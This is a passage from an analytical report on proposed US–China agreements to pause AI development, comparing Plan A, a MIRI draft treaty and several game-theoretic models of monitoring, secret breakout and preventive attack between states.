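Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China in 2029. AI development would continue under supervision until a pause from 2035 to 2040. The plan requires chip counts and data-centre audits. It also requires AI research to be open, so that neither side can secretly build up better methods.

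The six years before the pause may be the most useful part of the plan, because inspectors would have time to learn what they can and can't detect while the power shift was still fairly small. But the agreement would have to survive the start of two new US presidential terms, in 2033 and 2037, before development resumed. The Iran deal did not survive the first change of president. China would probably change leaders too, since Xi would turn 82 in the year the pause began and 87 in the year it ended.

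The restart would come at a sensitive moment because the paused systems could already do much of the work of AI researchers. If progress then sped up tenfold, a one-month head start would equal a ten-month lead at the old pace. Sharing research openly and counting chips reduce this danger by letting both countries restart from nearly the same place. In Fearon's model, fast progress gives neither side a reason to attack if both advance equally.

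Even if the two countries were equal in 2029, they might not be in 2040. Open research would mostly help the country that was behind, which is now China. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and a country with spare power could fill new data centres faster once the limits ended. To prevent one country from pulling ahead, the agreement would need to fix each country's share of total compute, as the naval treaties fixed shares of battleships, and keep those shares in force for some time after the restart.

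If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the compute they had built since signing it. If compute had grown tenfold by then, each side would lose nine-tenths of its chips. By the rough arithmetic used earlier for air strikes, better algorithms alone would take about two years to make up the loss. That would be a long response window, but chip factories would keep running, so the country that could replace its chips faster would pull ahead. The United States gets most of its best chips from Taiwan, which China claims, and a breakdown would make the island's factories even more valuable.

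The means of destruction create their own risks, because a false report of cheating could lead a government to wreck equipment worth trillions of dollars. A government planning a breakout might also destroy its rival's data centres first, hoping to disable the rival's switches before the rival could use them. For the arrangement to be stable, each side must still be able to retaliate after the other strikes first, as with nuclear weapons.

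### The MIRI draft: a halt without a date

The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. The draft would stop AI's advance much earlier than Plan A, which would let AI reach the level of top experts.

The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. A lower limit would apply to further training of a finished model. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running continuously would need about two years to reach the training limit, so someone with a small unregistered cluster could not exceed it quickly. People could keep using existing AI systems.

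Better algorithms would gradually weaken a fixed limit on computing, so the draft also forbids research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is probably the draft's weakest point, because a few people can do such research with little equipment. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their terms would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them immediately, but warned that later advances could undermine the terms and that governments lacked the political will to sign.

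The halt would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. Because it has no end date, no government would face a last chance to strike on a known day. But the two countries have no agreed test for whether a superintelligence is safe. The country that expected to gain from restarting would have a reason to accept the evidence of safety, and its rival would have a reason to doubt it. The dispute that would come in 2040 under Plan A could then begin whenever one side's scientists announced that they could build superintelligence safely.

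A halt at today's level would leave Chinese laboratories some months behind, with no legal way to catch up through larger training runs. Beijing might resent that, but it should find a fixed gap much less frightening than a growing one.

Penalties for violations escalate from measures such as trade restrictions to sabotage and armed force against AI hardware. A state may withdraw after giving notice, but the others could still act against it if it resumed dangerous work. The United States and China could credibly enforce these terms on a smaller country, much as Kennedy considered working with Khrushchev to stop China from getting the bomb. Their threats to enforce the terms against each other would be as hard to believe as the threat MAIM relies on.

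### Who would use the time

Many opponents of a pause think the other side would exploit it. In 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote the MAIM proposal, said that a pause would simply benefit China. Bessent objected in September that China would not pause, but Schmidt's objection would apply even if China kept every promise, because a pause that both countries observed would still give the one behind time to catch up.

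Chips are the clearest case. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may buy under licence because it is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. If he is right, a long pause could give that industry time to catch up, and China would resume AI development in a much stronger position than it holds now. Counting chips in data centres wouldn't prevent this, so an agreement would have to cover chip factories as well, or Washington would have to accept China's stronger position.

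The United States and China already have a temporary truce over tariffs, and analysts suspect Beijing of using it to buy time. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, interpreted Xi's aims at the Beijing summit in May as extending the trade truce and "buying more time and strategic space for China". This is a reading of Chinese motives, and a government can want time to fix its economy without planning to break an agreement.

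According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and they expected tighter American controls to follow. The United States did tighten its controls in November. As further grounds for suspicion, Beijing could point out that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

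These suspicions make a truce harder to sign, but they also suggest that the immediate danger of preventive war is low. American officials say that the United States is ahead, and Chinese commentators say that China is gaining. If leaders in both capitals privately believe their own side's account, neither government expects to decline, so neither has a motive for preventive war. If a government began to fear losing the race, both a truce and an attack would start to look attractive.

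The fear of secret breakout has better historical support than the other objections. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments had long suspected cheating but could not prove its scale. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. An AI truce based on declarations alone would encourage similar cheating, so the MIRI draft and Plan A both include inspections.

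### Could the leading side promise restraint?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest consider how the United States, if it stayed in the AI race, could try to convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. According to research they draw on, a state can make a promise more credible by making it more damaging to break, for example by staking its reputation or its alliances on it. It can also give up the means of breaking the promise or let others share control of them. In AI, that could mean joint control of the strongest systems, or technical limits on what they will do that a rival's experts could check.

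Patell and Guest think this is hardest when a rival is certain that only the United States will get the new capabilities. Even then, they think major policy commitments combined with technical breakthroughs might work. It is easier when the rival is unsure about American capabilities and intentions, as a real government would be.

The worked example, in which each period is a year, shows how sensitive a promise is to changes of government. The rising side's chance of winning a war increases from 0.4 to 0.6, and it promises to keep leaving the declining side 0.6 of every prize after that. If it kept its word forever, peace would be worth 0.6 to the declining side, compared with 0.5 for attacking now. But a later government may break the promise, which would leave the declining side with 0.3.

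| Chance each year that the promise fails | Value of peace to the declining side | Attack now? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | no |
| 2% | 0.55 | no |
| 5% | 0.51 | no |
| 10% | 0.46 | yes |
| 25% | 0.39 | yes |

The promise stops working once its yearly chance of failure passes about 5.6 per cent, or roughly one in five over a four-year presidential term. After the American withdrawal from the Iran deal, a foreign government could easily put the chance higher than that, and the promise would then be too weak even if the president making it were sincere.

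The declining side can tolerate more doubt about a promise if it is also unsure that the technology will shift power. If it thinks the shift is equally likely to come next year or never, it tolerates up to about a 22 per cent chance each year that the promise will fail, or 63 per cent over four years. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate a problem with relying on promises alone. As AI advanced and the shift became more certain, the tolerable yearly risk would fall from 22 towards 5.6 per cent. A promise that reassured Beijing in 2027 might no longer reassure it in 2030, even if the leading state's intentions hadn't changed.

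Restraint would therefore need to become more binding as capabilities grew. The leading state could start now with little more than a declaration, admit observers to its laboratories later, and accept shared control before it had anything that could threaten a rival's survival. Each step requires the leader to give up more than the last, and the leader has less to fear from refusing it. A government that intends to take the later steps has good reason to commit to them early, while its rival can still punish a refusal.

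## How long an AI pause could stay safe

A pause can become less safe even while both countries comply. If chips keep accumulating, a country that starts cheating in the second year will progress faster than one that started in the first, and its rival will have less time to respond. Gan models this for a leading country and a follower six months behind, and works out how long both would keep choosing to cooperate.

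### Why the response window shrinks

In the model, the follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning closes about a tenth of the gap each month, and at the start it accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If only the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as it gets closer. It closes the last part of the gap mostly through its own research, which is slow, so it takes 12 months to erase a six-month lead.

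The 81 per cent follows from two assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project, a six-month lead and 12 months to catch up. If the lead were eight months and catching up still took 12, the share would be about 58 per cent.

If both countries pause, the gap between their best AIs stays the same. But compute in the model keeps doubling every six months, and research capacity doubles every year, more slowly than compute because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A follower that began cheating one year into the pause would need 8.6 months to catch up, and one that began after two years would need only 5.7. Neither country's best AI would have changed before the cheating began, so comparing them would show no shift in power. Gan contrasts this with Powell's theory, in which power itself shifts.

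### What cooperation is worth and what monitoring costs

Each country can pause or secretly advance, and its payoff depends on what both do:

- 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time
- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it keeps waiting while its rival advances

To calculate these payoffs, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2, so a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

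Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race. Inspections help because a country that discovers its rival's secret programme in time restarts its own, which cuts the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. If the chance of timely discovery is 32 per cent, cheating has an average payoff of 2.5, no more than pausing honestly. With a 12-month response window, inspectors have that chance if they take 31 months on average to find a secret programme.

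As the response window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. Cooperating is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. At the assumed price, 1.5 buys inspectors who need 18 months on average. They are fast enough only until month 18.9, when the response window shrinks below 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Slowest average detection that still deters (months) | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring |
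|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

In month 24 the two countries could still deter each other from cheating, but both would rather race, which is worth 1.0.

Deterrence here means only that a country doesn't gain from cheating on average. At the threshold, a country that broke out anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. Even the most thorough monitoring that both countries would pay for at the start would catch only about half of all breakouts in time. Cutting the success rate to one in ten would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either would pay for. The inspections deter a government that weighs gains and losses as the model assumes, but one that wanted the lead more would probably get away with cheating.

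### What would make a pause last longer

Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation going through month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. The pause doesn't break down at that point, because the scheduled restart is then closer than the 4.2 months a secret programme would need to catch up.

This suggests choosing a pause length that fits the response window. At the full monitoring cost, cooperation would not fail during a pause of up to about 26 months, because by month 18.9 too little time would remain for a secret programme to overtake the leader. This is an inference from the published figures. A cheat could still narrow the gap before the restart, which the game does not count as a loss. Plan A's pause would last five years, and a rough extrapolation of the catch-up times suggests that cooperation would fail about three years in, even if monitoring cost half as much.

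The agreement could also require both countries to do the same safety research, and inspectors could check that they did. In the model's simulations, this cuts the chance of catastrophe during a three-year pause by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the game, lowering the 10 per cent risk to 6.8 per cent. Pausing is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, both countries are less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring, and cooperation lasts through month 25.5. The gain disappears if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

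A slow response shortens the pause. If a country needs one month to restart after discovering a breakout, cooperation ends in month 14.8, and if it needs two, in month 10.9. Faster growth in compute also shortens the pause. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end in month 10.9. By the same logic, a complete freeze on new chips would stop the window from shrinking, though in practice better algorithms could shrink it too.

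### When the rivals are more equal

The 12-month catch-up time depends on the follower having far less compute than the leader. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind but with equal compute would need only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but the model's formula implies that it would last only about five months.

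If the two countries are also equally capable, any secret progress immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. An agreement can then hold only if a small lead is useless. If a breakout must produce a 12-month lead to be decisive, cooperation lasts through month 12.4, but if a six-month lead is enough, cooperation never starts.

Chip controls therefore have opposing effects. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would lengthen its initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. But controls might also convince Beijing that it would end up with less control of AI than Washington, whether the two countries paused or raced. If the follower expects a 45 per cent share instead of half, it gains less from cooperating and more from a breakout, and the last safe date moves up from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

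### What the model leaves out

In the model, the follower benefits from a breakout as soon as its AI overtakes the leader's frozen AI. But the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, even if it waited out the whole three-year pause while the follower cheated. So the danger depends on whether a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example for coercion or attack.

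The cost of monitoring covers inspectors and equipment but not the secrets inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman think the risk of exposing such secrets makes arms control rare. In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone", because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspecting one would expose the other. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance through separate hardware. That could make inspections less intrusive, but a secret training run in a civilian data centre would remain hard to find. If inspections also exposed secrets worth 0.5 to each country, a third of what it gains by cooperating, the 18.9 months would shrink to about six.

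Inspectors in the model also never raise false alarms, and the leader's response window stays fixed at 12 months. Most important for the risk of war, a country that discovers a breakout can only resume its own development, not attack.

### If the leader could also strike

The leader's response window is closing, and the theory of preventive war suggests that the leader might attack before it shuts. The analysis below is an inference that adds this option to the published game. Suppose an attack on the follower's AI programme leaves the follower with 0 and gives the leader the same payoff, after allowing for retaliation, whether or not the follower has cheated. At each review of the pause, the leader can renew it, race or attack.

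The leader's threat to attack a cheating rival is credible only if attacking is worth more than 1.0. Otherwise the leader would rather race, and the threat changes nothing. When the threat is credible, a rival has more to lose by cheating, so a 22 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it, instead of 32 per cent. The pause can then last longer because it can rely on weaker and cheaper inspections, but when the pause fails, the leader attacks.

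| Value of attacking to the leader | The pause holds until | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | month 19 | both race |
| Just above 1.0 | about month 31 | attack |
| 1.3 | about month 25 | attack |
| 1.5 | about month 20 | attack |
| 2.0 | it never starts | attack at once |

A credible threat of attack can therefore prolong a pause by up to about a year, but the pause then ends in war. In this game, a leader can't get the longer pause without the war, because if it is worth attacking a follower that cheats, it is also worth attacking one that has become too quick without cheating.

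For the United States and China, the top row seems the most plausible, given Mazarr and Fearon's doubts about attacks between nuclear powers. But attacking could become more attractive as the pause went on. After a year, three-quarters of the follower's compute would be new, and destroying that much would lengthen the response window from 8.6 months back to 12.

Covert sabotage could be worth more than 1.0 even between nuclear powers, since it is less risky than bombing, but that option might not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on cooperation and deterrence, points out that developers might learn to block covert attacks. It says deterrence would then be dangerously unstable if it relied on threats of missile strikes.

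The 68 per cent success rate also affects when a frightened government would attack. In the earlier worked example, the declining side attacked once it put the chance of a successful secret breakout above a threshold of 6 to 28 per cent, depending on how generous its rival was. If 68 per cent of attempts succeed, it would attack once it put the chance of an attempt above 8 to 41 per cent.

### A race in which waiting doesn't help

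*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two countries close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy wins a prize unless its AGI causes a catastrophe, which would hit both countries. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a catastrophe would cost each country 150, and AGI deployed now has a 50% chance of causing one. Leaving aside development costs, the expected value of deploying first is 50 − 75 = −25, and that of letting the rival deploy first is −75. Each country therefore deploys, even though it expects to lose by doing so.

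A worse catastrophe doesn't change this. If the loss were 1,500, the two figures would be −700 and −750, and going first would still be better by 50. Tan calls the range of cases in which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change these payoffs. A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. With a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe from its own AGI and 50 per cent from its rival's, the advantage of going first rises from 50 to 75, and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. Matched safety research might reduce this motive too.

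Inspections help in this game while both countries are far from AGI. A leader that can see its rival is years away can take more time over safety. Once AGI is close, inspections can set off a rush, because a lagging country that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan calls this "breakout" instability, though the lagging country need not be breaking any agreement. That country could instead attack, but the game leaves out this option.

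### Games in which a pause can pay

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between cautious and accelerated development. Suppose reaching AGI first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a cautious country has a 25 per cent chance of beating an accelerating one. A country that accelerates while its rival stays cautious raises its own chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent, a gain of 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. Suppose also that acceleration by either country creates risks for both. If those risks lower each country's payoff by less than 2, both accelerate. If they lower it by more than 2, mutual caution is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because once one country accelerates, both bear the risks and the other does better to accelerate too.

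In a longer version, the countries choose again every round until AGI arrives, earning smaller returns from AI along the way. Suppose the shared risk carries a loss of 1 and a cautious country earns 0.2 more per round than it would by speeding up. Caution is then stable only while the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 17 per cent. Abraham and colleagues keep that chance fixed, but their formula suggests that cooperation would weaken as AGI drew near, much as in the other two games. A pause that stopped progress would keep the chance low until development resumed.

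In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a racing country runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins and a pausing country runs none. The result depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with the gain from winning safely. For evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about who would win, the paper's formulas give these thresholds:

- Below 1.6 times the gain, both countries race.
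- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above 8.9 times, each will pause even if the other races.

Unequal rivals can end up in a worse situation, in which the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. If the leader would win an even contest 88 per cent of the time, this happens when a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above 1.4, the leader will pause whatever its rival does, but the laggard won't pause until the ratio reaches 3.6.

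The pause in this game never expires, and no country can cheat on it. A pausing country can still win the race, so the moratorium is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt. According to the paper, if countries chose repeatedly whether to pause, pausing might be rational only until getting ahead was worth more than extra safety.

### Why the games disagree

Tan attributes the disagreement with the RAND model to timing, because Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race has begun, while the suicide region arises in a race already under way. In practice, what matters most is whether both countries can wait. In the example with a prize of 100, if both could hold off until the risk of catastrophe fell to 5 per cent and then had equal chances of winning, each could expect 47.5 − 7.5 = 40, far better than −25. But the rival in that game will deploy if its opponent doesn't,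 so they can't both wait. Inspections could make it possible for both to wait, so their cost and speed matter a great deal.

The games also differ on how fear of catastrophe affects a pause. It makes no difference in the suicide region, and it makes a pause easier in the two games where both countries can choose caution. In Gan's model, either too much or too little fear can prevent cooperation. If racing would carry an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research lowers the risk enough to make the threat credible by month 6.1, and cooperation then holds until month 10.4. If racing would carry only a 28 per cent risk, cooperation isn't worth the monitoring it requires and fails almost immediately.

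*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, has the only one of these games in which countries can strike first. In its simplest version, countries sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first each make the rivalry less stable. Only growing shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, might make cooperation possible. Abraham and colleagues find that repeated rounds can help cooperation, because a country that speeds up once can expect its rival to speed up in every later round. But countries in their game can't attack each other, and in Tingley's experiment a longer future gave declining players more reason to fight.

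In several of the games, a bigger prize for coming second makes restraint easier. If the loser in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gets 30 per cent of the winner's prize instead of nothing, the threshold for a mutual pause between equals falls from 1.6 to 0.8. When a catastrophe would do far more damage than development costs, the loser's share has to be nearly half to close the suicide region. Tan suggests a treaty under which the winner would share its gains afterwards, but this would run into the commitment problem, because nobody could make it do so.
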